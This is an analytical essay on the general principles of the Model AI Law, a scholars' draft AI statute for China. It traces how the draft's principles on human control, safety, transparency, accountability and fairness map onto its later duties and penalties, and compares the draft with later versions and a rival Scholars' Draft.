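# The general principles of Zhou Hui's Model AI Law: people-centred, safe, fair, transparent and accountable AI

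## Who wrote the Model AI Law and what its opening chapter is for

The Model AI Law (人工智能示范法) is a draft AI statute for China. A group of scholars led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a large state research institution, wrote it and published the first version in August 2023. It has no legal force. China does not yet have an AI law, and the group offers the draft as a reference for the officials and legislators who may one day write one.

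The draft opens with a chapter of general principles. AI should be people-centred, under human control, safe, transparent and explainable. Those who build, offer or use it should be accountable for their own part and should not treat people unfairly. Such principles are common in AI ethics documents worldwide and are easy to write. They have a more definite function in a statute, but their effect would depend on the later articles and on whether the legislature ever takes up the text.

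### Zhou Hui, the team and the versions

When the first version appeared, Zhou was deputy director of the CASS Cyber and Information Law Research Office and chaired a research project on AI ethics and regulation, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, a set of short expert comments. DigiChina is a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy. The title page of its bilingual *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) credits the draft to the research group of a CASS project on the state of China's AI ethics review and regulation, not to Zhou by name. That origin probably helps explain why the draft makes ethics review a legal duty (Article 40).

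*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* lists thirty names, with Zhou first and the others in alphabetical order by surname. One of the thirty, Wang Jun, gave a commercial reason for the project when the first version came out, arguing that consumers' distrust of AI holds the industry back and that clear obligations would improve the business environment.

The drafters planned from the start to revise the text. Version 1.1 followed on 7 September 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), a notice by the law firm Akin, describes it as an update on safety and the division of responsibilities, with more changes to come. Version 2.0 went online on 16 April 2024 as *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024).

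Version 3.0 was formally released on 29 March 2025 at a forum on AI and the rule of law, according to Yang's Legal Daily article *智能向善的新解法*. *Promoting AI Security* (2025), from Hong Kong's privacy regulator (PCPD), which sent a speaker, gives the same date for the forum and places it in Guangzhou. The June 2025 date often given for version 3.0 is that of the multilingual edition, which Zhou and colleagues issued on 28 June. Version 3.0 appears to be the latest version.

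### What can happen to a scholars' draft

Academics in China often write a full bill when the government announces that it will legislate. Graham Webster, who introduces the DigiChina forum, says that the whole effort sometimes stalls, but that sometimes the scholars' text feeds directly into legislative work and visibly influences the official draft that the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, puts out for comment.

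Webster's example of the second outcome is China's Personal Information Protection Law, and CASS was involved there too. In 2003 the State Council Informatization Office, a body under China's cabinet, commissioned a CASS team to study the subject. Zhou Hanhua, a CASS legal scholar, recounts in DigiChina's *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History* (2021) that the team surveyed other countries' laws, finished its draft in 2005 and published its research in three volumes in 2006. Very little happened after that, and the official draft came out only in 2020.

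Zhou Hanhua gives two reasons for the gap. First, a government restructuring in 2008 moved the Informatization Office's work to a bureau inside a ministry, and the bill lost much of its momentum. Second, there was less demand for the bill, because cloud computing and big data had barely arrived before 2010 and misuse of personal data was not yet the public grievance it later became. Meanwhile, the legislature added offences involving personal information to the criminal law in 2009, adopted a decision on protecting online information in 2012 and revised the consumer law in 2013. By the time officials returned to a general statute, technology and the surrounding law had changed so much that, in Webster's judgement, the 2005 text was no longer suitable. Little of it appears in the law that took effect in 2021.

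So the idea of a statute survived for sixteen years, but most of the wording did not. Some of the expertise carried over, since Zhou Hanhua took part in both efforts. The Model AI Law is at a disadvantage in one respect, because a State Council office had asked for the 2005 draft, whereas Zhou Hui's team worked from an academy research project. Even the official request did not guarantee the earlier draft's success. But Zhou Hui's team has kept revising its text, which should help keep it current.

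### Where the official AI law stands

According to the official record, the State Council, China's cabinet, released the circular with its 2023 legislative plan, which included an AI law, on 6 June, though the DigiChina forum dates the announcement to May. TechNode's *China includes AI law in this year's legislative work plan* (2023) also gives the June date and reports that the draft would go to the NPC Standing Committee, the smaller body that passes most Chinese laws between the annual full sessions.

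That reading was too hopeful. The State Council sorted bills into two groups in its annex to the plan. Seventeen, including laws on food security, energy and academic degrees, were due for submission to the Standing Committee, and each had a named drafting body. More than thirty others were only being prepared for submission, and a place in this group signalled a fairly weak intention to legislate. The AI law was in this second group, between a broadcasting law and a law on pharmacists, with no drafting body named.

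Official interest picked up again in 2026. On 12 March the justice minister, He Rong, told reporters that China would accelerate research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). On 11 May the State Council and the NPC Standing Committee both released their plans for the year, which Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026) quotes. The State Council wanted faster progress on comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The Standing Committee asked the bodies concerned to press on with research and drafting, and would schedule a review as circumstances allowed. The change of wording since 2023 may matter, because the earlier plan named a bill, the "draft Artificial Intelligence Law", while the 2026 plans refer to a field of legislation without specifying its form.

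The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning ministry, has since made similar promises. Its spokesman Jiang Yi promised in July to speed up work on the AI law, as the Hong Kong Economic Journal reported in *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. On 3 November another commission official, Wang Ruomeng, announced that China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, alongside separate laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. The business news outlet Caixin reported the announcement in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) and added that China still had no unified national law devoted to AI, which remains true in early December 2026.

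China has no single statute on AI, but departmental rules cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, and the legislature has added provisions on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. Some Chinese scholars think this is the right order. Zhi Zhenfeng, who like Zhou Hui works at CASS, argued in the Legal Daily interview that regulators should first deal with concrete problems field by field, and that a unified law should wait until lawmakers understand the technology, its uses in industry and the record of the existing rules. CASS therefore has no single position on the question. Other groups have also drafted AI laws. A rival group of scholars published its proposal in March 2024, and Caixin announced another, from Zhejiang University, in an October 2026 headline.

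### How the draft is built, and its main terms

Version 1.0 has 73 articles in seven chapters. The first chapter sets out the general principles (Articles 1 to 14). The next five cover state support for AI, a system of permits and registration, the duties of AI developers and providers, the regulator's powers, and legal liability. A short closing chapter contains definitions. The drafters define AI broadly, as automated systems that work with some autonomy towards particular goals and can affect a physical or virtual environment by predicting, recommending or deciding.

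The Model AI Law regulates mainly through a **negative list**, a government list of AI products and services that no one may develop or provide without first getting a permit. A new National AI Office would draw up the list and revise it from time to time. An applicant must be a legal person established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge, must employ specialists in areas such as human supervision, and must have emergency plans suited to the risk. The office would have 45 days to decide on a complete application, and could extend that by ten days.

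A product on the list can go ahead once it has a permit. Johanna Costigan, one of the DigiChina commentators, describes listed items as "off-limits", which is stronger than the text. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer in the same forum, is closer when observing that the draft contains no list of prohibited applications.

Everything outside the list needs only **filing**, which means registering with the regulator. Within ten working days of starting to offer the product, the provider must submit its contact details, the type of algorithm, the area of use and a self-assessment of safety. Filing therefore does not delay a launch the way a permit does, and the effect of the scheme depends on how long the list is. Article 23 gives two criteria for the list: how important the AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, tampered with or misused it. A regulator could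 use these criteria to justify a very short list or a very long one. Mingli Shi, a privacy lawyer, complained in the forum that the draft has no details or criteria for the list, and this is mostly right.

The duties fall on people in three roles:

- A **developer** (the translation has "researcher and developer") designs algorithms, labels training data, or trains and tests models. The Chinese definition covers those who do *only* this kind of work.
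- A **provider** offers AI, or technical support for it, either for commercial purposes or to the public. A free public service counts.
- A **user** is a person or organisation that makes use of AI.

Read literally, these definitions make a company that trains a model and also sells access to it a provider, and a bank that buys a system to score loan applicants a user. They assign no role to the applicants. Qiheng Chen, another contributor to the forum, thought that separating developers from providers was a clear improvement on China's rules for generative AI, which treat both as "service providers". The draft puts most of the burden on providers, but developers must help them with tasks such as explaining an algorithm or assessing a model's risks, and cannot refuse by citing business secrets.

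The Chinese word 安全 is hard to translate throughout the law because it means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from attack or from threats to the state). The translators of version 1.0 chose between the two by context and wrote "safety/security" where they thought the drafters meant both.

### What general provisions do

Chinese statutes normally open with a chapter called 总则, or general provisions. It sets out the law's purpose, whom it covers, which principles apply and which authority is in charge. Agencies consult it when they write detailed rules, and officials and judges can use it to interpret ambiguous articles later in the law. It usually sets no penalties. Fines appear in the chapter on legal liability and usually apply to breaches of specific duties.

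The Model AI Law follows the pattern, though its fourteen opening articles differ in kind. Articles 4 to 8, on people-centred AI, safety, transparency, accountability and fairness, apply to anyone who develops, provides or uses AI. The next three, on energy saving, innovation and international cooperation, are mainly promises about what the state will encourage or support. Article 14 contains outright bans, including one on generating content that incites subversion of state power.

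The general penalty clause, Article 61, covers breaches of Articles 34 to 51. In serious cases the fine can reach 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue. The numbering appears to be off by one, because the range includes Article 51, which lists the regulator's own tasks and which no company could breach, but omits Article 33, the main safety duty. Articles 33 to 50 are exactly the chapter on developers' and providers' duties. The opening chapter is outside both ranges, so nobody would be fined under Article 61 merely for building AI that was not "people-centred".

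The principles might also have legal force through other provisions. Under Article 66, developers and providers can owe compensation if they fail in "their obligations under this Law" and their AI causes damage by infringing someone's rights, unless they prove they were not at fault. Article 67 allows public-interest lawsuits over breaches that affect many people. Neither article is confined to the chapter on duties, so a court could conceivably treat Article 8's rule against unreasonable differential treatment as an obligation in its own right. A phrase like "direct intelligence for good" would be harder to treat that way.

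The more ordinary use of such a chapter is as a guide to what the rest of the law leaves open. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, the organisation behind the translation, was an early reader who used it this way to find out which AI capabilities the drafters considered high-risk. The provisions on the negative list seemed unclear, so Jason Zhou went back to the first chapter and found human control, data security, transparency and anti-discrimination among the main concerns. A regulator writing the list might well start there too.

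Chinese scholars disagree about whether a technology law should rely this heavily on principles. Zhou Hanhua defended the approach in 2021, when the personal information bill dealt with automated decisions in general terms. Most legal researchers, Zhou Hanhua argued, lack the technical knowledge to specify in detail how to judge whether a deep learning system is explainable or fair, so the law should set the principle and let regulators and companies apply it. Zhi Zhenfeng takes nearly the opposite view on AI, telling Legal Daily that a law that tries to cover every industry at once risks becoming a set of empty principles, and that rules for particular fields can be more exact. In the same interview, Dai Xin of Peking University wanted legislators to concentrate on the overall framework, namely which social values everyone in the industry must take seriously and who has the authority to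 decide each kind of question.

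## What the 2023 draft's principles say and which duties enforce them

Articles 4 to 8 of version 1.0 each set out a principle in a sentence or two. Most of the duties that could enforce them are in the fourth chapter, which starts at Article 33. The draft does not explicitly link the two chapters, but some of the headings match closely, and the others are fairly easy to pair by subject.

| Principle | Closest later provisions | Who must comply | Fine under Article 61? |
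|---|---|---|---|
| People-centred AI and human control (Art. 4) | Supervision staff and safeguards (25), human takeover (50) | Permit applicants; providers on the negative list | For Article 50 only |
| Safety/security (Art. 5) | Testing (33), incidents (34), risk management (38), safety evaluation (39) | Developers and providers | Yes, except for Article 33 |
| Transparency and explainability (Art. 6) | Notices (35), explanations (36) | Providers, with developers' help | Yes |
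| Accountability (Art. 7) | Traceability (33), audits (46), compensation (66) | Developers and providers; audits for providers only | For Article 46 only |
| Fairness (Art. 8) | Prevention of bias (37) | Developers and providers | Yes |

The principles apply to users, but the fourth chapter covers only developers and providers, so users do not appear in the third column. A hospital or an employer that buys an AI system would therefore have principles to follow but almost no specific duties.

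The English text on DigiChina uses "should" in both the principles and the duties, which makes them look optional. The Chinese word is 应当, the usual term for a legal obligation. A bilingual edition of the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of China* (2021) translates the same word as "shall". So the principles are binding in form, but most of them have no penalty attached.

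### People-centred AI and human control

Under Article 4, work with AI should be people-centred and "direct intelligence for good", people must always be able to supervise and control the AI, and the ultimate goal must be human welfare. An inspector could check only the requirement for human supervision and control. No later article defines human welfare or requires a company to show that its product promotes it. The ethics review in Article 40 probably comes closest to such a requirement, but that article only requires developers and providers to follow existing national rules.

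The draft puts human control in this article and not in Article 5, on safety. The later duties also separate the two. Article 33, the general safety duty for all developers and providers, does not mention human control, which returns only in the rules for the negative list. To get a permit under Article 25, an applicant needs "safe and controllable" technical safeguards and full-time staff who know about human supervision. The Chinese text also requires these staff to be suited to the risk, a condition missing from the English. Article 50 requires a provider on the list to ensure that people can intervene or take over at any time while the AI is running by itself.

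That is much narrower than Article 4, which covers everyone and every system. A company that develops a listed model but leaves others to offer it must hire supervision staff to get its permit, but Article 42, which sets out the extra duties of listed developers, does not mention takeover. A chatbot or trading program outside the list is subject to no control requirement beyond the principle itself.

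In the DigiChina forum, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI saw these provisions, together with Article 43 on foundation models (large models that serve many purposes), as further evidence that Chinese and international experts were converging to some degree on the risks of the most advanced AI. The text supports this, since the drafters clearly had autonomous operation in mind. But Jason Zhou also found the draft unclear about the negative list, including how it would relate to the science ministry's ethics reviews. This is a serious gap for human control, because the takeover duty applies only to what is on the list.

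If the regulator left foundation models off the negative list, Article 43 would still require their developers to manage security risks, stop serving companies that seriously break the law, set up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders, and publish an annual social responsibility report. These duties are checks on the company, and none requires that a person be able to stop a running system.

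### Safety and security

Article 5 requires everyone to take "necessary measures" to protect the AI and its related network data. The duties that enforce it are the most detailed in the draft. Under Article 33, developers and providers must test a system before release, keep it stable and consistent with its intended purpose throughout its life, and repair and disclose vulnerabilities. The English version describes the tests as covering AI risks "associated with network data". The Chinese puts "network data" and "AI" side by side before "security risks", so the drafters may well have meant broader tests that cover both kinds of risk.

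Under Article 34, a developer that has a security incident must act at once and notify the provider. The provider must contain the problem, tell users, and report to the regulator how the incident happened, how far it spread and what users can do about it. A provider that can effectively prevent actual harm need not tell users unless the regulator requires it. The developer must also check whether the fault arose during development. If it did, the developer must warn the other providers and suspend the product until the problem is solved. This is sensible for a model that many companies build on, because one flaw can reach all of their products.

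Article 38 adds a requirement for continuous risk management. Providers must identify and assess risks before and during use, take "reasonable and necessary" measures, and keep the records for at least three years. Developers must similarly manage risks in design, data collection, choice of model and testing. The draft sets no level of risk at which a company must withhold a product, which leaves much to what the regulator considers reasonable. Article 39, on safety evaluations, is a single sentence that refers to other national regulations.

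Article 38 also requires developers to share their risk records with providers, on the condition that trade secrets are protected. A developer could use this condition to withhold a good deal of information, so Qiheng Chen overstated the article's effect in expecting the draft to stop developers from using business secrets as a pretext for evading their responsibilities. Article 36, on explanations, has no such condition.

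### Transparency towards whom

The English translation of Article 6 is hard to follow. It requires companies to ensure that the purpose, principles and effects of AI "adhere to the above". The Chinese text is clearer. It requires those concerned to take necessary measures to *explain* the purpose, principles and effects of the AI they develop and use.

Article 35 implements part of this by requiring notices. A provider must tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the setting, and must label synthetic media. Before use, it must also inform users of the product's basic principles, purpose and main operating mechanisms, its permit or filing details, and their rights and remedies. Minors, elderly people and disabled people must be able to understand this information. When AI has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, Article 36 also lets users demand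 an explanation of how the product reaches its decisions, and complain if the explanation is unreasonable. The provider may take account of the risk, the setting and the state of the technology when it responds, so it could give a limited explanation if nobody can fully explain the model.

Johanna Costigan doubted in the DigiChina forum that the public would be the main beneficiary of three of the draft's proposals: the National AI Office, the separate requirements for developers and providers, and the negative list. Costigan expected these to give the party-state, but not necessarily the public, a clearer view of AI development.

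This is largely right about who receives which documents. The regulator gets a safety self-assessment for a product outside the list, and a full safety assessment, a catalogue of technical documents and summaries of logs for a product on it. The public gets a permit or filing number, and the draft does not require anyone to publish the assessments.

However, Costigan's remark leaves out some rights that the public could use directly. Articles 35 and 36 operate between companies and users, without involving the state. Article 31 lets any person or organisation report unlawful work on listed AI, and the regulator must verify and deal with the report. Under Article 32, anyone with doubts about listed AI can ask the regulator for clarification and is entitled to a prompt response. Articles 31 and 32 apply only to the negative list, although Article 51 gives the regulator a wider task of handling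 complaints about AI. Article 32 also partly fits Costigan's description, because citizens learn what the state chooses to pass on and cannot question the company directly.

### Accountability and fairness

Under Article 7, those who develop, provide or use AI are each responsible for their own activities, which makes it harder for a provider to blame everything on the developer, or the reverse. An investigator needs records to find out who did what. Article 33 requires developers and providers to keep a system traceable so that they can locate the cause of an accident, and Article 47 requires providers to keep automatically generated logs. Providers must also audit input data, algorithms, models and output data at least every two years (Article 46). They could apparently do this themselves, though the regulator can demand an audit by a professional institution if it has found a significant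 risk or a safety incident (Article 54).

Accountability also includes compensation. Article 66 requires the developer or provider to disprove fault, so claimants do not have to produce internal evidence, which they could rarely get. A court would set the amount by the claimant's loss or the company's gain, or by the circumstances if neither is easy to determine. The article omits users, so a claim against a company that only used a harmful system would have to rely on another law.

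Article 8 bans "unreasonable differential treatment" of individuals and organisations, and requires attention to the needs of groups such as minors, elderly people and disabled people. China's data protection law already used the same Chinese phrase, but only for prices and other terms of a transaction. Article 8 omits that limit, so its ban would also cover hiring, school admissions and policing.

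The matching duty is in Article 37, which requires developers to "effectively prevent" harmful bias and discrimination when they label data, design models and test them. Providers must do the same by managing input and output data. The article does not specify a test for bias or which groups to compare. Read literally, the draft's definitions also make a company that trains its own model and sells it only a provider, so it would have no duty to prevent bias in training, even though many of the largest AI companies work this way. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this, and a regulator would probably treat such a company as both developer and provider.

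### The other opening articles

Under Article 3, the state should balance development with security and regulate in an "inclusive and prudent" way. Several later provisions apply this lenient approach. The regulator would list minor violations that it would not punish (Article 55) and run trial schemes with reduced liability (Article 56). A company that breaks the law could avoid an administrative penalty if its compliance programme passes an evaluation (Article 69).

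The promises of state support are in Articles 9 to 11 and include promoting the sharing of public computing power. Article 12 names the National AI Office as the lead authority, and Article 13 gives companies, industry bodies, the public and users a role in governance.

Article 14 is stricter than the principles before it. It requires AI activities to adhere to "socialist core values" and bans generating content that, among other things, calls for the overthrow of the socialist system, damages the national image or undermines social stability. It also bans monopolistic practices and protects privacy, reputation, and consumers' and workers' rights. Like the earlier principles, it carries no fine under Article 61. Its political content rules would still be enforced, because they largely refer to what other laws prohibit, and Article 68 sends serious violations to the police or the criminal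 courts.

### Fines and faulty cross-references

Article 61 sets separate penalties for ordinary and serious breaches. For an ordinary breach, the regulator orders a correction, gives a warning, confiscates illegal gains and suspends or ends the service. Only a company that refuses to correct the problem is fined, up to one million yuan, and the managers responsible are fined between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. In serious cases, the company can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 4% of revenue, and managers up to one million yuan. The regulator can also suspend the business or have its licence revoked.

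The drafters evidently modelled this on China's data protection law. Fines for serious violations of that law have the same 50 million yuan ceiling, with 5% of turnover as the alternative, according to the penalty provisions reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter VII (Art. 66 - 71)*. The draft also provides for individual compensation and public-interest suits, which Future of Privacy Forum's *China’s New Comprehensive Data Protection Law* describes as part of that law's enforcement system.

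The range in Article 61 starts one article too late to cover the safety tests in Article 33, so a company could not be fined under it for skipping them. The regulator could still summon the company and demand changes if it found a significant risk, and could suspend a permit after a major incident. An injured person could also rely on Article 33 in a claim for compensation.

Two other cross-references look wrong, and the Chinese original shows that the translators did not introduce the errors:

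- Article 63 punishes work on listed AI without a permit, with a fine of up to 4% of revenue. It cites Article 32, which is about the regulator answering questions. The permit requirement is in Article 24.
- The second paragraph of Article 64, which the English version leaves out, deals with providers that end a service without cancelling their filing. It cites Article 42, on listed developers. The cancellation duty is in Article 49.

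One cited article number is eight too high and the other is seven too low, so a single late insertion cannot explain both errors. More likely the drafters rearranged the text several times without updating the references. Article 63 also says "these Provisions" where the rest of the draft says "this Law", so the sentence may come from a template for a lower-level regulation. These errors matter little in a discussion draft, and Article 63 describes the offence clearly enough to show its purpose. In an enacted law, however, a company facing a fine of 4% of its revenue would certainly use them in its defence.

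### A rejected job applicant

A hypothetical case shows how the provisions work together. A retail chain buys a tool that scores job applications. A university laboratory trained the model, and a software company sells the product. The tool gives a low score to a woman with a two-year gap in her employment, because few of the successful people in its training data had such gaps. The chain rejects her without anyone reading her application. Many of the other applicants with gaps are mothers.

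The laboratory is a developer, the software company a provider and the chain a user. The applicant has no role under the draft's definitions.

**Human control.** The duty to allow human takeover applies only if the tool is on the negative list. It may well not be, because the list's harm criterion is about attacks, tampering and misuse, and this tool has worked as designed. Even if the tool were listed, Article 50 would only require the software company to make human intervention possible. The chain would not need to have a person check the rejection, and the applicant could not demand a check.

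**Safety.** The software company should have tested the tool and assessed its risks. If unfair rejections count as a risk under Article 38, the company should have records of how it dealt with them. The draft does not give the applicant access to those records.

**Transparency.** If the tool had interviewed her through a chatbot, the provider would have had to tell her that it was an AI. But it processed her application without interacting with her, so she may never find out. Article 36 gives "users" a right to an explanation. The chain is a user and can ask why the tool gave her a low score, but she apparently cannot.

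A court might read Article 36 more broadly, because the right arises when a product has a major effect on *individuals'* rights and interests, and it would be odd to reserve it for the company making the decision. But Article 66 refers to "the user or affected individuals or organizations", so the drafters knew how to include people like the applicant when they wanted to. The narrower reading of Article 36 is therefore safer.

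**Fairness and accountability.** She has a better case here. Article 8 forbids the chain to treat her unreasonably but sets no fine for doing so. Under Article 37, the laboratory should have prevented harmful bias in training, and the software company should have managed the tool's output. If they failed, the regulator could order corrections and eventually fine them. She could also claim compensation from both under Article 66 as an affected individual, and they would have to prove they were not at fault. She would still need to show that the rejection infringed her rights and caused her damage, which is difficult because she might not have got the job anyway. If the tool had turned away many mothers, public prosecutors could sue the software company under Article 67.

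Existing law already gives her more than the draft does on the central point. Under Article 24 of the data protection law, an *individual* can demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects her, and can refuse a decision made only by automated means. Both rights apply against the organisation that handles her data, here the retail chain. Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* adds that such an organisation should carry out an impact assessment beforehand and keep the records for at least three years, the same period as in Article 38 of the draft. The chain's main duties therefore come from the data protection law, and it has hardly any under the draft.

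Hunter Dorwart anticipated this kind of difficulty in the DigiChina forum. He said companies could add some of the draft's duties, such as impact assessments and record-keeping, to their existing data protection work, but the different roles in the two laws would be harder to reconcile, particularly when companies divide liability among themselves in contracts.

Dorwart also noted that, as far as he knew, nobody had enforced the existing rules on automated decisions by 2023. Those rules also apply to public authorities, and Wang (2026), in *China*, reports that no citizen has yet taken the government to court over an automated decision. The best-known scandal came in 2022, when officials in Henan province turned people's COVID-19 health codes red to keep them from protesting about a bank fraud. After a public outcry, a few low-ranking officials were demoted. Wang's account does not cover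 private employers, so it leaves open whether an applicant would do any better against a retail chain.

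## How later versions and a competing draft restate the principles

Zhou Hui outlined version 2.0 in May 2024, a month after its release, in a short article for *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024) ("An AI Law: Necessity and Feasibility"), a symposium in a Beihang University journal. Six of the eight contributors had helped write the rival Scholars' Draft, so both sides explain their choices in the symposium.

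### The principles in version 2.0

Zhou wants the opening chapter to set out principles of governance, human autonomy, safety, transparency and explainability, and fairness, and ends the list with 等 ("and others"). "Governance" probably refers to the balance between development and security in Article 3 of version 1.0. "Human autonomy" (人类自主) appears where version 1.0 had "people-centred". The list does not mention accountability.

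Neither difference is good evidence that the drafters changed their minds, because Zhou gives only labels and the list is open-ended. The outline also covers accountability elsewhere, giving developers and providers separate duties and ending with a chapter on legal liability. If the new label reflects the text, it may be an improvement, because it is closer to the part of Article 4 that an inspector could check.

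Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, list the principles slightly differently, as safety, transparency, fairness and human oversight. They too leave accountability off the list and discuss it under liability. All five authors appear to be among the thirty drafters of version 3.0. They say the team issues new versions to keep up with the technology while keeping the core principles. The different labels are therefore probably loose summaries of a fairly stable chapter.

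Zhou says the chapter on duties should turn the principles into measures and procedures that companies can carry out and regulators can supervise. Its general duties include ensuring fairness and explainability, reviewing ethics and security, and keeping a system safe throughout its life. So the drafters meant the duties to match the principles, which version 1.0 left readers to work out. But Zhou does not mention human autonomy among these general duties, and version 1.0 likewise required human takeover only for products on the negative list.

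Zhou also defends broad wording, arguing that where legislators cannot yet settle a question, they should set a general direction and leave room for later rules. That is reasonable for a technology that changes this quickly, but Zhou is less tolerant of vagueness in risk categories. The drafters wanted to avoid unclear risk grades because these would make it harder for companies to plan and raise their compliance costs. Unclear principles could have the same effects, at least until the regulator writes detailed rules.

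### What versions 2.0 and 3.0 add

Under version 2.0, the national AI authority would set up an ethics expert committee to study ethical questions and guide ethics reviews. Version 1.0 only told companies to follow the existing review rules, so a committee could help put the "people-centred" principle into practice. Its independence is doubtful because the regulator would create it, and Zhou does not mention any power to block a product.

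Version 2.0 also eases the requirements on small providers by limiting filing, outside the negative list, to products above a certain number of users. If the regulator counts customers rather than the people affected, a hiring tool with forty corporate clients could be exempt even though it scores many thousands of applicants.

Open source attracted more attention at the launch, as Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) shows. Under Zhou's model law, those who provide free, open-source AI could have their liability reduced or waived under certain conditions. The main reason is that they can hardly control what others do with their models, as Han Xuzhi, one of the Scholars' Draft authors, says in the symposium. Han would exclude them from the law altogether. Zhou's conditional relief seems better, because the developer of an open model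 is often best placed to warn people about a flaw in it, and the conditions could include a duty to do so.

Zhou's outline would also relax some duties to protect personal information during the development of foundation models. This would help developers but give less protection to the people whose data they use, and a general commitment to people-centred AI does not specify how much less is acceptable.

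For version 3.0, Zhou and colleagues describe new clauses on end-user rights and whistleblower protection, and ethics review throughout an AI system's life. Whistleblower protection would support accountability most directly, since employees often know about a skipped test or a biased dataset long before the regulator does. The value of the end-user rights clauses depends on who counts as an end user. The rejected applicant in the earlier hiring example would gain nothing from them unless they also cover people affected by a user's decisions.

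Version 3.0 also has a "safe harbor" for generative AI, a rule that protects companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. The drafters intend it especially for cases where the cause of harm is uncertain or many parties share responsibility. Cheng Ying, another Scholars' Draft author, had argued in the symposium for a similar rule, under which providers would avoid liability by removing unlawful material once notified. Cheng reasoned that service providers have little technical control over the systems they offer.

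A safe harbour would make it harder for injured people to win claims. If its conditions were lenient, claimants could lose much of the benefit of version 1.0's presumption of fault and would still have to prove that the AI caused the damage.

### The Scholars' Draft

The competing proposal, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) published as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, covers much the same principles in a different arrangement:

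| Version 1.0 | Zhou's outline of version 2.0 | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Development and security (Art. 3) | Governance | Innovative development (Art. 4) |
| People-centred AI and human control (Art. 4) | Human autonomy | Ethics (Art. 3); human intervention (Art. 9) |
| Safety/security (Art. 5) | Safety | Safety and accountability (Art. 7) |
| Transparency and explainability (Art. 6) | Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability (Art. 6) |
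| Accountability (Art. 7) | Absent from an open-ended list | Safety and accountability (Art. 7) |
| Fairness (Art. 8) | Fairness | Fairness and impartiality (Art. 5) |

The Scholars' Draft adds a principle of proper use (Article 8). It requires everyone to respect social morality and professional ethics, and encourages developers to build in limits that prevent illegal uses.

Ethics is the first principle, and Article 3 requires a people-centred approach that respects "personal freedom and dignity". The wording probably matters more than the order, because freedom and dignity reappear in Article 50, which defines the "critical AI" that carries extra duties. One category is AI that significantly affects individual rights and interests such as life, freedom and dignity. A hiring tool might qualify even when it works as designed, whereas under version 1.0 it could easily stay off the negative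 list.

The Scholars' Draft is weaker on human control than Version 1.0. Article 9 requires developers and providers to set up human supervision "in accordance with law", which leaves other provisions to define what that supervision involves. For critical AI, they must also make it easier for users to supervise the system. They may interrupt the system in an emergency, whereas Version 1.0 makes human takeover a duty for listed products.

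The biggest difference is the separate chapter on users' rights (Articles 32 to 40). It includes provisions on equality, information, privacy, workers' rights and help for people who find digital services difficult. Article 35 protects anyone whose rights or interests an AI product may significantly affect, not only users. They can demand an explanation, reject a decision made solely by AI, and ask the provider to redo it with human participation. If the provider refuses or delays, Article 40 allows a lawsuit.

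The rejected applicant would be better off under this draft. She could ask why the tool gave her a low score, and Article 32 requires developers and providers to avoid gender discrimination. But her rights under Article 35 are against the AI provider, which here is the software company, not the retail chain that rejected her. The software company could explain or redo the score but could hardly reconsider her application. Article 37 bars employers from punishing or dismissing workers on the basis of AI alone, but it does not mention hiring, so she could not safely rely on it.

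Zhang Linghan's symposium article explains the emphasis on rights by arguing that innovation should never undermine individual rights and that placing ethics first should keep the industry in line with human values. Zhang is just as concerned about growth, repeating the official line that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity, and wants the law to exempt scientific research and free open-source AI. In a longer article, *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024) ("What Kind of AI Law Does China Need?"), Zhang argues that the law should aim to promote development and that its design should reflect humanism. This leaves open which should prevail when protecting a right would hinder development.

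Yang Jianjun argues that the law should first guard against attacks, misuse and accidents, and then promote the industry on that basis. Yang wanted "safe and accountable" to be a single basic principle, as it is in Article 7. Yang uses a broad idea of safety, taken from a 2023 Chinese white paper on AI security standards, that includes reliability, transparency, explainability, fairness and privacy. This would make most of Zhou's principles parts of safety. Separate principles seem more useful, because a system can be secure and reliable and still treat people unfairly.

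Wang and colleagues contrast the Model AI Law's "centralized, precautionary framework" with a more flexible, tiered Scholars' Draft. The contrast is fair on regulatory oversight, since Zhou's team wants one national authority and a permit system, while the Scholars' Draft leaves supervision to existing departments and has no general permit requirement for critical AI. But it is misleading on individual rights, where the Scholars' Draft requires more of companies than version 1.0 of the Model AI Law does.

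### Trust or capability as the organising idea

Two Chinese legal scholars proposed different starting points in 2026. Wang Yi's *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* ("Trustworthiness as the Purpose of AI Legislation", 2026) argues that legislators are stuck trading safety, efficiency and innovation against one another. Wang, who works at the same CASS law institute as Zhou, describes a 2025 article by Zhou as one attempt to balance these values.

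Wang Yi would instead make trustworthiness the law's central purpose. Wang argues that without trust, companies spend heavily on isolating their data, users hesitate to adopt AI, and regulators fall back on strict advance approval, all of which slows innovation. A law that makes decisions explainable and remedies available would reduce these problems, so that safety and innovation support each other. Four principles would serve this purpose: building trust, grading AI by risk, adapting rules to the setting, and sharing governance among the state, companies and the public.

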